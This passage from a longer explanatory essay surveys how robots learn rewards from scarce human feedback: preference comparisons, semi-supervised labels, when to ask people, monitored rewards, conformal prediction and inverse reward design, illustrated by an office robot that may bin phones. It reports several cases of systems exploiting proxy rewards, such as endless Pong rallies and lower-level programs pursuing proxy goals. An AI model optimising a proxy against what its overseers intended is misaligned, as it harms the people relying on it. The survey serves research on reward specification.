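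The factor of 1,000 means that one judgement uses as many resources as 1,000 episodes. If it used only as many as 54 episodes, the two learners would be about equal. That could happen with a physical robot whose episodes are slow and whose results a person can judge at a glance.

Unlabelled episodes, which nobody has scored, can still teach the robot how the world responds to its actions. Suppose a labelled episode shows that a phone on a desk earns a reward of 1, and in unlabelled episodes the robot picks up flat objects and gets them to a desk nine times out of ten. The robot can then work out that picking up the phone to take it to a desk is worth about 0.9.

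A robot can also use unlabelled episodes to learn when one easily measured signal predicts another, such as when a check for visible dirt matches a person's answer. But it can't learn from these episodes, however many it has, whether somebody wanted a phone it threw away, because a phone and a wrapper fall into a bin in much the same way.

### Training a reward model from comparisons

A common way to stretch human judgements is to train a reward model on them and let it score every episode. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, did this by asking people which of two video clips they preferred. Their method runs three processes at the same time:

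1. The system practises, and a standard learning program adjusts its policy to increase the reward that the model predicts.
2. The system selects pairs of clips from this practice, each one to two seconds long, and shows them to a person. The person picks the better clip, calls them equally good, or says that they can't compare them, in which case the system drops the pair.
3. A training program adjusts the reward model to fit all the answers so far.

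The reward model predicts a reward for each moment of a clip. If these add up to *R*(A) for clip A and *R*(B) for clip B, the predicted probability that a person prefers A is

P(A preferred to B) = e^*R*(A) / (e^*R*(A) + e^*R*(B))

This formula is the *Bradley–Terry model*, which dates from 1952. Suppose clip A shows the robot putting a phone on a desk, clip B shows it dropping the phone in the bin, and their current totals are 2 and 0. The formula gives a probability of e²/(e² + 1), or 88%, that a person prefers clip A.

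The training program then calculates a loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's answer. If the person prefers A, the loss is 0.13. If the person prefers B, it is 2.13, and the program changes the model much more. Only the difference between the totals matters, so adding 5 to both would leave the probability at 88%.

People also make mistakes, even when one clip is clearly better. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10% chance that a person answers at random, which keeps the predicted probability that the person prefers a given clip between 5% and 95%.

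They used comparisons because people found it much easier to compare clips consistently than to score them consistently. Arbital's essay on efficient feedback adds that scores need continual adjustment as a system improves and its judges become stricter, whereas the same model of comparisons keeps working.

#### What the 2017 experiments achieved

On eight simulated robotics tasks, training with 700 human comparisons nearly matched training on the true reward. Results on seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons, were more mixed. The system did better than ordinary training at the driving game Enduro but failed to get past the first level of Qbert, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing.

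People took three to five seconds to answer the average question, and the experiments required between 30 minutes and five hours of human time. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the system's interactions with its environment. Christiano and colleagues also taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, a task with no ready-made reward, using 900 comparisons and less than an hour of human time.

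The comparisons had to continue throughout training. When the reward model learned only from comparisons made at the beginning, the system sometimes learned to avoid losing points in Pong but not to score them, which led to extremely long rallies. This is a form of overoptimisation, and new comparisons can correct it by covering the behaviour the system has learned since.

A quick comparison of short clips fully evaluates a robot's behaviour only if the clips show everything that matters, as they more or less do for a backflip. For a cleaned room, the comparison may be another proxy, because a two-second clip of a phone landing in a bin doesn't show its owner looking for it the next morning.

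### Practising where no reward is available

Sometimes a robot can measure its reward in one place but not in others. A laboratory might have sensors that track every object, for example, while an office has none. *Generalizing Skills with Semi-Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (Finn, Yu and colleagues, 2016) presents S3G, a method for this situation.

S3G trains a policy where the reward is available and treats that policy's attempts as examples of good behaviour. In the settings without a reward, it alternately fits a reward under which the examples score better than the robot's current attempts, and trains the policy to increase that reward.

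Finn and colleagues tested S3G on four simulated tasks. The settings without a reward were harder or more varied, for example with a wall 0.5 metres high instead of 0.2. The table gives success rates over a wide range of settings.

| Task | Trained only where the reward was available | S3G | Trained with the true reward everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Going round an obstacle | 65% | 79% | 36% |
| Reaching with an arm of varying mass | 75% | 98% | 80% |
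| Reaching for a target seen by camera | 69% | 92% | 100% |
| Jumping over a wall | 56% | 79% | 86% |

On two tasks, S3G did better than training with the true reward. Finn and colleagues suggest that the learned reward gave the robot more guidance on its way to the goal.

For the arm of varying mass, S3G used 200 attempts with a reward and 900 without. By Christiano's measure, the 900 extra attempts raise the total effort from 200,200 to 201,100, less than half a per cent, while the success rate rises from 75% to 98%. But extra practice doesn't always help. A simpler method fitted a reward model to the labelled attempts, then used the model's predictions as rewards for further practice. It succeeded only 29% of the time on the obstacle task, compared with 65% for no extra practice.

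S3G assumes that the objective is the same in every setting and that the robot's earlier attempts illustrate it well enough. If an office robot's examples all show it clearing wrappers off a floor, S3G would probably train it to match those examples in rooms with phones by leaving nothing on the floor.

### How accurate does the reward model have to be?

In *Semi-supervised reward learning for offline reinforcement learning*, Konyushkova, Żołna and colleagues (2020) studied a simulated robot arm that learned four tasks from recordings, such as putting an object into a box and stacking a banana. For each task, about 4,000 recorded episodes were available for training the reward model.

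The researchers tried two kinds of label. They marked whole episodes as successful, using 181 to 371 episodes per task, or marked success and failure at every moment of 16 to 47 episodes. They initially assumed that every unlabelled episode was a failure throughout, although some were successes. The reward model then scored all the recordings, and the arm's policy learned from those scores.

With either kind of label, the best methods came close to the score from training on the true reward. Imitating the successful episodes achieved between a third and two-thirds of that score. Using the moment-by-moment labels without the unlabelled recordings gave much less reliable results. With the recordings, even eight times as many labels made little difference.

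These label counts leave out the 59 to 101 episodes per task that the researchers labelled to choose between reward models. Including them raises the total for the insertion task from 16 to 117. The labels came from the simulator's true reward, so they contained no human errors.

Konyushkova and colleagues found that some reward models that were poor at telling success from failure still produced useful policies, but this depended on the learning program. The one they mainly used, CRR, imitates recorded actions and gives more weight to those that do better under the learned reward. Another program, D4PG, reached reasonable scores on two tasks with the true reward but failed completely with a learned one. They suggest that CRR is less affected by errors in the reward because it stays close to imitation, but say this needs further investigation.

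### Results on real robots in 2025 and 2026

Researchers have since trained real robot arms with very few human comparisons. In *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Luu, Kim and colleagues (2026) used five comparisons of video clips for lifting a banana and ten for opening a drawer. Their program then labelled another 2,000 pairs of clips for the banana and 3,000 for the drawer. It inferred people's preferences from how closely the unlabelled clips resembled the labelled ones, which it measured with a video model already trained on clips of everyday human activities.

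With the extra pairs, the arm lifted the banana in eight of ten trials and opened the drawer in seven of ten. With the human labels alone, it succeeded in five of ten trials on each task, and the reward model for the banana gave high rewards to part of a failed attempt. Ten trials are too few to rule out luck, but the extra pairs also helped in simulation. On four manipulation tasks with ten labels each, they raised average success from 31% to 68%, close to the 71% achieved with the true reward.

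Five comparisons were not the only human work, because someone also steered the arm through 50 attempts at each task from a keyboard. Other methods use different kinds of human input:

- *USER* (2026), a system for training robots in the real world, used about 1,600 labelled camera frames to recognise whether a peg was in its hole. Training on this signal worked about as well as training on rewards from a person.
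- *Residual Reward Models* (2025) starts with a rough reward based on prior knowledge and learns a correction. Five volunteers compared 400 pairs of animations of a window-opening task. The method learned faster and succeeded more often than PEBBLE, an established method without the rough reward.
- *RARM* (2026) turns a single successful demonstration into a reward by estimating how far each new image has progressed towards the goal. It addresses a weakness of earlier progress-based models, which could give high rewards to states that look right but are physically wrong.

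A phone in a bin passes both tests, since the room looks clean and nothing is physically wrong. The tests lack information about what people want, which richer comparisons can supply. Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, point out that when one attempt is faster and another is safer, it's unclear which a person should prefer overall. They let people name the qualities that mattered, such as speed or carefulness, and compare the attempts on each one. The reward model takes the name of a quality as an input, and the policy learns to aim for high scores on all the qualities.

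This raised success by 38 percentage points over methods that used a single overall preference or a simple success signal. The tests covered two simulated tasks and four on a real arm, including folding shorts and setting a table. A person judging a cleaning robot could record that one attempt left the floor cleaner but took less care of people's belongings. They would still need a clip that included belongings.

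Some physical skills take far more human help. *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) reports a method that averaged 82.5% success on five real tasks, compared with 58.0% for the leading alternative. Training took 63 minutes on average, and people intervened in 32.3% of the robot's steps. That is roughly 20 minutes of human control per task, plus the time spent watching.

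### Feedback that covers many cases at once

In *distant supervision*, people give the system information about its decisions as a whole, or rough hints that apply to many of them, instead of judging cases one by one. Amodei and colleagues give the example of telling a language system that sentences contain at least one noun on average.

An office manager might know from lost-property reports that about 1 in 500 objects on the floor belongs to someone. If the robot has logged 10,000 objects, about 20 should be belongings. A reward model that predicts none must be wrong, and the training program can penalise it for the difference between its total and the expected 20. But the total doesn't identify which objects are belongings, so a model could match it by labelling 20 wrappers as belongings.

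A more specific rule, such as "Anything with a screen belongs to someone", labels every phone, tablet and smartwatch in the log at once. Such labels are weak, because the rule is wrong about a smashed phone that its owner has thrown away, and it doesn't cover earrings. Amodei and colleagues also warn that such methods may need changes to work for robots, because a robot's actions affect which cases it meets next.

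A few judgements of large pieces of work could also guide many small actions. In *hierarchical reinforcement learning*, a top-level program chooses broad steps, such as clearing a meeting room, and lower-level programs carry them out. People could occasionally evaluate the whole office, while the top-level program rewards the lower-level ones for each completed step. Amodei and colleagues note that the lower-level programs may do things that don't serve the top-level goal, because their reward is only a proxy for that goal.

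#### Correcting a robot that treats everything as trash

*One-shot Policy Elicitation via Semantic Reward Manipulation* (Tabrez, Leonard and Hayes, 2021) showed how one sentence can correct a reward. A robot arm, Sawyer, had to clear the trash from a table, but its reward treated every object there as trash. Another robot, Movo, had the correct information and watched.

When Sawyer reached for an energy drink, Movo inferred the faulty reward from the movement. It predicted what Sawyer would do next and identified the outcomes that should have carried a penalty. It then searched for the least costly set of descriptions that covered those outcomes and said, "There is a Bad Reward when energy drink is in the trash". Sawyer updated its reward and made a new plan.

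The statement can be inexact. In a simulated evacuation, Tabrez and colleagues show that telling someone "the center hallway is on fire" can lead them to the best route even if only part of the hallway is burning. Similarly, "electronics are not trash" would save the phone, though it would also leave some dead batteries on desks.

The method assumes that the robot interprets the words correctly and that the fault is in its reward, not its vision. Someone also has to know that the object is valuable and notice the mistake before the robot drops it in the bin, as someone did with Movo.

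### Good averages and rare objects

Most of this reduction in human judgements depends on similarities among common cases. A few comparisons can provide labels for thousands of other clips because the clips resemble one another. But a phone on the floor also resembles a wrapper in several ways, so a robot could mistake it for one.

Suppose, as before, that 0.2% of objects are valuables, and that each clip shows the robot handling one object chosen at random. Ten comparisons involve 20 objects, so there is only a 4% chance that any of them is a valuable. Even 700 comparisons would include only about three valuables on average. A reward model that gives high scores for throwing away every small loose object could therefore fit nearly all the answers, and if it is wrong only about valuables, its accuracy is 99.8%.

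Automatic labelling could reinforce the mistake. People preferred clips of wrappers going into the bin to clips of wrappers left on the floor. A program that matches clips by appearance might therefore label a clip of a phone going into the bin as better than one of a phone left on the floor. Luu and colleagues discard labels with weak scores, but this wouldn't remove a label based on a close match to the wrong clips. They acknowledge that biases in the video model can carry over into the learned reward, and recommend careful evaluation before any safety-critical use.

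Konyushkova and colleagues found that imperfect reward models can suffice, but they measured average performance on tasks with one clear goal. Scattered errors can partly cancel out over many episodes, while a reward model that overvalues throwing phones in the bin makes the same error every time.

A very large training set does not guarantee the right values either. *Robometer* (2026) describes a reward model trained on more than a million episodes from 21 types of robot, including failed attempts. This model led an arm to open the wrong drawer more often in the experiment by Luo and colleagues.

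A few labels can still teach a robot a great deal if they cover the right cases. The labels for wrappers and furniture fitted 31 rules. Seven of these require an object only to be small, loose or light, or some combination of these, and a single label for a phone on the floor eliminates them. Eight more also require the object to be crumpled, and a robot following any of them would still throw away a crumpled receipt that somebody needs. One label for that receipt would eliminate all 15 rules.

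## When should a robot ask a person?

A robot can get a missing label by asking a person about an object before it acts. Each question interrupts somebody, so the robot has to choose which objects to ask about.

### Discard, keep or ask

Let *p* be the chance that somebody wants the object, *L* the loss if the robot discards a wanted object, *k* the loss if it keeps a piece of rubbish, and *c* the loss from asking a person. The expected loss is *pL* for discarding and (1 − *p*)*k* for keeping. For asking, it is *c* if the person answers correctly and straight away. The table uses *L* = 300, *k* = 1 and *c* = 0.5, so discarding a wanted object is as bad as leaving 300 wrappers on people's desks.

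| Object | *p* | Discard | Keep | Ask | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candy wrapper | 0.0005 | 0.15 | 1.00 | 0.50 | Discard |
| Unfamiliar card | 0.1 | 30 | 0.90 | 0.50 | Ask |
| Phone | 0.99 | 297 | 0.01 | 0.50 | Keep |

Asking has a lower expected loss than discarding when *p* is above *c*/*L*, or 1 in 600, and a lower expected loss than keeping when *p* is below 1 − *c*/*k*, or 1 in 2. The robot should ask when *p* is between these limits. The range shrinks quickly as questions become more annoying. If *c* rises to 0.9, the robot should ask only when *p* is between 0.3% and 10%. Once *c* reaches *Lk*/(*L* + *k*), just under 1 here, it should never ask. The robot can always keep the object, with a loss of at most 1, so a question about a single object can't save more than that.

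This depends on the robot's estimate of *p*. Suppose a small beige hearing aid lies on the carpet and the robot's vision system mistakes it for a sweet. The robot sets *p* at 0.0005, as it would for a wrapper, and bins the hearing aid without asking. Lowering the query cost would help only if it fell below 0.15, and then the robot would also ask about every sweet and wrapper.

An accurate *p* would include the chance of such a mix-up. If one apparent sweet in 400 is something valuable, *p* is at least 0.0025, the expected loss from discarding is at least 0.75, and the robot should ask about everything that looks like a sweet. If the rate is one in 1,000, the expected loss is about 0.3 to 0.45, depending on how often people want the real sweets. Discarding them all is then the best policy, even though the robot will eventually throw away a hearing aid. To find the true rate, people have to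 check some of the objects the robot was sure about.

### Asking over many decisions

An answer can be useful for more than one object. Suppose a new kind of leaflet appears in the office, and there is a 0.1% chance that people want to keep leaflets of that kind. Discarding one loses 0.3 on average, which is less than the loss of 0.5 from asking a question, so it isn't worth asking about a single leaflet. But if the robot will find 200 of them, discarding them all loses 60 on average, and one answer could show whether to keep them. The *value of information* is the average improvement in later decisions from an answer.

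*Active reinforcement learning*, the problem that Krueger and colleagues studied, formalises this choice. At each step, the system decides whether to pay *c* to see its reward, which counts towards its total either way. In the simplest version, a *multi-armed bandit* (named after slot machines), the system repeatedly chooses among a few actions, each with a fixed average reward that it doesn't know. Its *regret* over *n* rounds is the expected value of

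Σ (μ* − *R*ₜ + *cQ*ₜ)

Here μ* is the average reward of the best action, *R*ₜ is the reward in round *t*, and *Q*ₜ is 1 if the system asked to see that reward and 0 otherwise. Regret therefore counts both bad choices and questions.

#### Why one-step reasoning stops too early

A system that weighs the penalty for one question against the benefit of one answer usually stops asking too soon. For example, a robot may have learned to favour binning leaflets so strongly that only three contrary answers in a row would change its policy. One more answer can't change the policy, so its one-step value is zero. But if there is a 10% chance that three more answers would change the policy, and the change would reduce the total penalty by 100 over the rest of the job, the three answers reduce it by 10 on average, while asking for them adds only 1.5.

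Krueger and colleagues propose a rule that looks further ahead. The system estimates how many questions in a row would bring the second-best action level with the best. It keeps asking while the cost of that many questions is less than a set multiple of the expected regret from committing to the action that currently looks best. In simulations with 10,000 rounds and query costs of 2 and 50, this rule never quite beat the best alternative, but it was more robust than the others to different query costs.

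#### How much harder learning becomes

A system's worst-case regret grows in proportion to *n*^(1/2) if it sees every reward without penalty, and to *n*^(2/3) if it incurs a penalty each time it sees one. Krueger and colleagues attribute the difference to the penalties incurred in telling two similar actions apart, and a rough calculation that ignores constants reproduces both rates.

Let Δ be the difference between the average rewards of two actions. Because individual rewards vary, the system needs about 1/Δ² observations to tell which action is better. If observations carry no penalty of their own, it loses at most Δ each time it tries the worse action, or about 1/Δ in total. If it never learns which action is better, it could lose *n*Δ over *n* choices. The loss is largest when these two amounts are equal, at Δ = *n*^(−1/2), and is then *n*^(1/2).

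Suppose each question adds *c* to the loss, however similar the actions are. Telling apart two actions whose values differ by Δ takes about 1/Δ² questions, which add *c*/Δ² to the loss. Setting this equal to *n*Δ, the loss from choosing the worse action in all *n* decisions, gives Δ = (*c*/*n*)^(1/3) and a loss of about *c*^(1/3)*n*^(2/3). For a million decisions and *c* = 1, the loss is about 10,000, compared with 1,000 when questions add no such loss. The system asks about 10,000 questions, or one for every 100 decisions. For 1,000 decisions it asks about 100, or one for every ten, so longer jobs need more questions in total but fewer per decision.

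#### Asking for a time and then stopping

The best strategy in this bandit problem is to ask for a while and then stop for good. If a question isn't worth asking now, it will be worth even less in the next round, because the system will have no new information and fewer rounds left in which to use an answer.

That argument assumes that the number of rounds is known, that each action's average reward never changes, and that no new kinds of object appear. The robot in the earlier Good–Turing example met about one new kind a day. If it asked questions for six weeks and then stopped, it would handle any kind that arrived later using what it had learned about other objects. Its designers could make it ask again whenever it met a new kind, but it would have to recognise the kind as new, and it would fail to do so for a hearing aid that looked like a sweet.

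#### Which steps are worth a question

In a task with several steps, some questions are useless because the answer can't affect what the system does. Krueger and colleagues give the example of the opening position in chess, which occurs once in every game however well the system plays. Similarly, a cleaning robot gains nothing by asking how people feel about it entering through the only door. It can also learn how objects move without asking anyone, and use that knowledge to choose better questions.

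One of their methods estimates how much the system would gain per episode from knowing a particular reward. In its basic setting, it multiplies this gain by the number of episodes left and divides by the query cost to get the number of times to ask. If knowing how people value leaflets would save 0.01 per room, each query costs 0.5, and the robot has 1,000 rooms left to clean, it should ask 1,000 × 0.01/0.5 = 20 times.

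This method worked well in a simulated corridor that forked near the end, where only the two final positions were worth asking about. In a plain corridor, it earned more reward than a method that simulated several questioning strategies and picked the best, but it asked so many questions that it did worse overall. Krueger and colleagues caution that these experiments were not a rigorous comparison.

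### Rewards that the robot can see only sometimes

Active reinforcement learning assumes that the system can see any reward by accepting a penalty. In practice, the robot may have to find the office manager first, or the manager may have gone home. *Monitored Markov decision processes* describe such cases. A Markov decision process is the standard mathematical model of a task in which each action affects what happens next. The monitored version adds a separate process, the *monitor*, that determines when the system sees its reward, though the reward counts even when the system can't see it.

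*Exploration With Partially Observable Rewards* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024) illustrates the difficulty with a corridor that has a small coin at the left end and a large coin at the far right. The agent starts near the left end and can see what a coin is worth only after pushing a button, which carries a penalty. The best policy is to collect the large coin without pushing the button, but the agent has to push it at some point to learn this.

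Many learning programs explore *optimistically*, giving anything untried a very high estimated value until the reward shows otherwise. In the corridor, such a program gives both coins very high estimates, so it takes the nearer one. It can't observe the coin's reward, so nothing corrects the estimate, and it takes the same coin in every later episode. It never pushes the button, because doing so carries a known penalty and the coin's estimated value is already as high as it can be.

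Parisi and colleagues solve this by basing exploration on how often the agent has tried each action, not on estimated rewards, so hidden rewards don't mislead it. Their method finds the combination of situation and action that the agent has tried least. If the agent has tried it too rarely for the time elapsed, the agent takes a quick route to that situation and tries the action. Otherwise, the agent does what currently seems best.

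They compared it with five other exploration methods in several small simulated worlds, using different monitors. One monitor let the agent ask for the reward but penalized it for asking, another had a button, and a third had several experts, only one of whom was available at a time. Over 100 runs of each combination of world and monitor, only the new method found the best policy in the vast majority of runs for every combination. When nothing was random and every reward was visible, simple optimism worked best. The new method also has to try every action in every situation many times. This is harmless in a simulator, but a robot in an office would have to try putting phones in the bin.

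#### Rewards that the robot can never see

Sometimes a robot cannot learn the reward however often it asks. Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues (2025) note in *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* that sensors may cover only part of a building and that supervisors may never be available in the evening. If a supervisor leaves, the task stays the same, but the system no longer learns how well it is doing.

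In one example, an agent can go right to a snake, up to some gold bars, or left to something it can never observe, which could be a snake or a treasure chest. After enough failed attempts to find out which, it assumes the worst and takes the gold, giving up the treasure if there was any. An agent that assumed the worst from the start would never look for rewards it could observe, so some training episodes focus on revealing rewards and the rest on earning them. The share of episodes for revealing rewards falls over time.

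In one test, a button made rewards visible with 100% probability in one version and 5% in the other, and some squares had a heavy penalty that the agent could never see. The newer method learned to avoid those squares in both versions, though much more slowly at 5%. The older method, from Parisi and colleagues, kept visiting them. Across 48 benchmarks, the newer method did significantly better than the older one in 43 and about equally well in the other five. The newer method needed 30% fewer steps when the researchers specified in advance how the 5% button worked.

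Kazemipour and colleagues also prove that the number of steps the method spends on a clearly worse policy is at most proportional to 1/ρ, where ρ is the smallest nonzero chance of seeing a reward. For a simpler bandit problem, they show that essentially no method can avoid this dependence on 1/ρ. This dependence matches the earlier calculation, in which the robot bins 1/*q* valuables for each one that people evaluate.

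#### Extending visible rewards to new objects

Those experiments used small worlds in which a program could store a separate estimate for every situation. Offices have too many situations for that, so a robot needs a reward model that generalizes from situations it has seen to new ones. Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2025), in *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, tested one with a simulated robot that waters house plants. The robot received a reward of 1 for watering a dry plant and -1 for watering a wet one. It could also ask someone to monitor it for a step, which reduced its reward by 0.2.

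With a reward model, the robot quickly learned to water properly and stopped asking. With two simpler methods, it kept asking. When it treated unseen rewards as zero, it asked for monitoring all the time, and when it ignored steps with unseen rewards, it asked every time it watered a plant. In another test, the robot saw rewards only in the left half of the room but still learned to water the plants on the right almost as well.

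Then they put cacti in the unmonitored half, where watering one reduced the robot's reward by 1. The robot watered the cacti about as often as the ordinary plants, although its input clearly marked them as different. It never observed the penalty, and nothing in its training indicated that the difference mattered. A version that planned for the worst plausible reward was more careful with unfamiliar plants.

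### Noticing that the labels leave the answer open

A deployed robot could ask a person whenever its labelled cases support more than one answer. Taylor and colleagues describe *KWIK learning* (short for "knows what it knows"), which works this way. The learner keeps every rule that fits its labels and acts only when they all agree. If they disagree, it asks and then eliminates the rules that gave the wrong answer.

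For example, the robot would ask about a phone on the floor, because it would discard the phone under seven of the 31 rules that fitted its labels for wrappers and furniture, and keep it under the other 24. Each answer eliminates at least one rule, so the robot needs at most 30 questions. If one of the rules is right and people answer correctly, it makes no mistakes.

The guarantee depends on the right rule being in the set. Suppose the robot can detect whether an object is small, loose, light or crumpled, but can't tell whether anybody wants it. It then has 15 rules, and under every one of them it would discard a crumpled receipt that somebody needs. Because the rules agree, the robot discards the receipt without asking.

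Taylor and colleagues noted in 2016 that efficient KWIK methods existed only for simple sets of rules. A variant allows for the correct rule being missing from the set, but the labels it needs could grow exponentially with the number of properties. Modern robots use neural networks with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, so researchers have looked for approaches that don't require a list of rules.

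### Conformal prediction

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) uses conformal prediction to decide when a robot should ask a person. Conformal prediction turns a system's confidence scores, even unreliable ones, into a set of plausible answers that contains the right one at a chosen rate. In the paper's system, KnowNo, a language model proposes four possible next steps, then scores its confidence in each and in a fifth option, that none of the four is right.

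The researchers collect calibration cases, for which people supply the right answer. For each case, they calculate 1 minus the model's confidence in that answer, so a high number means the model did badly. With 400 cases and a target of 85%, they would multiply 401 by 0.85, round up to 341, and take the 341st smallest number. If that number is 0.8, the robot treats every option with a confidence of at least 0.2 as plausible. For a wrapper, the model might give "put it in the bin" a confidence of 0.97 and the other options almost none, so the robot acts. For an unfamiliar card, it might give the bin 0.55 and a desk 0.35, so the robot asks which is right.

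The method works because a new case from the same source is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all 401, so the chance that its number is no higher than the 341st smallest is at least 341/401, or just over 85%. This chance is an average over possible calibration sets. In practice, Ren and colleagues used a stricter threshold, which gives 99% confidence that the rate holds for the particular set they collected. For tasks with several steps, they calibrated on whole sequences, using the model's lowest confidence in a right answer at any step.

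The researchers tested KnowNo on real robots. In an office kitchen, a wheeled robot put items in a drawer or in the recycling, compost or landfill bin. In another test, a robot arm sorted toy food according to a person's tastes. The comparison method added options in order of confidence until their total confidence passed a threshold, which the researchers set to give the same rate of correct plans as KnowNo.

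| Task and method | Plan correct | Task completed | Asked for help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen (target 85%), KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% of trials |
| Kitchen, comparison method | 87% | 75% | 81% of trials |
| Kitchen, no help | 62% | 51% | Never |
| Toy food (target 75%), KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 58% of steps |
| Toy food, comparison method | 76% | 72% | 72% of steps |
| Toy food, no help | 41% | 38% | Never |

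KnowNo met its targets for correct plans and asked for less help, but it still asked in 67% of cases. At that rate, a robot that handles 50 objects a day would ask more than 30 questions. The researchers made the instructions ambiguous on purpose, so a robot doing ordinary tidying would probably ask less often. A weaker language model, GPT-3.5, also met the kitchen target but needed help in 86% of cases.

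#### Where the guarantee stops

The guarantee holds only on average, so a robot could meet it and still be wrong about every valuable. If 0.2% of objects are valuables, as before, 400 calibration cases would include fewer than one on average, so valuables would barely affect the threshold. Taylor and colleagues had already objected that a rate such as 95% isn't enough when a single error could be very harmful.

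The new cases must also come from the same source as the calibration cases. If people calibrated the robot in a factory where workers lock their phones away, a phone on an office floor isn't equally likely to take any place in the ranking, and the calculation no longer applies. The robot may still ask about the phone, but there is no guarantee that it will. Ren and colleagues labelled 400 cases in between an hour and a half and four hours, so recalibrating is fairly quick. But somebody has to notice that the source has changed, and the new sample will still miss most rare objects.

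KnowNo also assumes that its written description of the scene is correct. If the vision system describes a hearing aid as a sweet, the language model chooses among sensible things to do with a sweet. Ren and colleagues name this dependence as part of the method's main limitation, and suggest including the vision system's uncertainty in the calibration.

#### Asking during a movement

Many newer robots use a *vision-language-action model*, which turns camera images and an instruction directly into motor commands instead of choosing from a list of options. Its mistakes often develop gradually, as when a gripper drifts away from its target. In *INSIGHT*, Karli, Shangguan and Fitzgerald (2025) trained small classifiers to use the pattern of uncertainty in these commands to recognise when such a robot needs help. Their data included 160 attempts at four toy-kitchen tasks in familiar arrangements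 and 469 in changed ones, some with objects the robot had never seen.

The table shows how often each classifier called for help, compared with a conformal threshold on a single measure of uncertainty. Ideally, a method would call for help often in attempts that fail and rarely in attempts that succeed.

| Method | Steps with a call, failed attempts | Steps with a call, successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
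| Conformal threshold | 11.8% | 3.1% |
| Classifier trained on labels for every step | 47.2% | 4.7% |
| Classifier trained only on success or failure | 10.5% | 0.8% |

The classifier with labels for every step also called for help earliest in failed attempts, after 5.6 steps on average, compared with 6.9 for the conformal threshold and 7.9 for the other classifier. But an expert had to judge every step in its training data and mark those that made no progress towards the task, and Karli and colleagues acknowledge that these judgements are subjective. A robot that smoothly carries a phone to the bin is making progress by its own measure of the task, so this kind of training would not teach it to call for help.

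*PACT* (2026) tests whether asking works over several days, with a robot that can either help straight away or ask a clarifying question first. The tests use five household scenes and ten simulated people, and some change the person, the scene or both from one day to the next. These changes help check whether a robot applies one person's answers to somebody else's belongings. One limitation is that simulated people don't get tired of questions.

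### Tired, unwilling and mistaken people

Repeated questions become more annoying, so *c* should rise during the day. If *c* is 0.5 for the first question and rises by 0.1 for each later one, it reaches 0.9 at the fifth, the same as the loss from keeping an unfamiliar card. After that, the robot should put any more cards on a desk without asking.

People may also refuse to help. *Mixed-Initiative Dialog for Human-Robot Collaborative Manipulation* (2025) describes MICoBot, a robot that estimates how likely its partner is to help. In one session, the estimate fell to 5% after two refusals in a row. The robot then explained that it couldn't use scissors, the person agreed to the next two requests, and the estimate rose to 80%. The robot relies too much on the person and may annoy them if the estimate is too high, and it attempts steps that it usually fails if the estimate is too low.

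The earlier calculation can include refusals. If a person answers with probability *h* and the robot otherwise keeps the card, asking has an expected loss of 0.5 + (1 − *h*) × 0.9. This is less than the 0.9 expected loss of keeping the card only when *h* is above about 56%. However, people's willingness to answer depends on the question. Someone who ignores a question about a leaflet during a phone call would probably want to be asked about a hearing aid, so a robot that uses one estimate of *h* for every question could stop asking even the important ones.

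Wrong answers do more harm than refusals. If people answer incorrectly 2% of the time, the loss from asking about the card is 0.5 for the question, 0.1 × 0.02 × 300 = 0.6 for cards wrongly thrown away, and about 0.02 for rubbish wrongly kept. The total of 1.12 is more than the 0.9 loss from keeping the card. With these numbers, the robot should stop asking about such cards once people are wrong more than about 1.3% of the time, and a tired person could easily be wrong more often than that.

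KnowNo's guarantee also assumes that people answer faithfully. If the robot asks in 67% of cases and one answer in ten is wrong, the guaranteed rate of correct plans falls from 85% to about 78%. A wrong answer does more lasting damage to a KWIK learner, which permanently eliminates every rule that disagrees with the answer. If a distracted worker says "bin it" about the phone, the robot discards the 24 rules under which it would have kept the phone, including the right one, and it will bin the next phone without asking.

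## What should a robot do when nobody can answer in time?

A robot that cleans an office at night may find an unfamiliar object and have nobody to ask. It has to rely on its reward, which its designers wrote or trained with other objects in mind. To act safely, the robot needs to identify which parts of that reward are reliable.

### The written reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that a robot should treat its written reward as evidence of what the designer wanted, not as the definition of it. In the paper's example, an engineer wants her robot to reach a target quickly and prefer dirt paths to grass. She tests it on maps with only those kinds of ground. The real world also contains lava, which she never considered, so her reward gives lava an arbitrary value. A robot that takes this reward literally may drive into the lava.

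The method uses the reward Alice wrote and the maps she wrote it for to infer what she wanted. It assumes she is more likely to write a reward if it leads to behaviour on those maps that is good by her standards.

The robot describes a route by counts, such as ten cells of dirt and one of grass. A reward gives each kind of cell a weight, and a route's total reward is the sum of each weight times its count. Let *w* be the weights Alice really wants and *v* the weights she wrote. Let *f*(*v*) be the average counts for the routes a robot would take on her maps if it followed *v*. The probability that she writes *v* is then

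P(*v* | *w*) ∝ e^(β *w*·*f*(*v*))

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and *w*·*f*(*v*) is the average true reward of those routes. β measures how good Alice is at designing rewards. If β is 0, she chooses at random, so her choice carries no information. If β is very large, she almost always chooses a reward that works as well as possible on her maps.

The robot knows *v* and wants to infer *w*, so it reverses the formula using Bayes' rule:

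P(*w* | *v*) ∝ P(*w*) × e^(β *w*·*f*(*v*)) / *Z*(*w*)

P(*w*) is the probability the robot gave to *w* before it saw Alice's reward. *Z*(*w*) is the sum of e^(β *w*·*f*(*u*)) over every reward *u* that she could have written. Dividing by *Z*(*w*) prevents the robot from favouring weights just because they make every route look good.

Calculating *Z*(*w*) exactly would mean planning routes for every possible reward, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues approximate it in two ways. The first uses a sample of rewards. The second treats Alice's reward as if she had demonstrated good routes on her maps, with β as the number of demonstrations.

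#### Why the value of lava stays open

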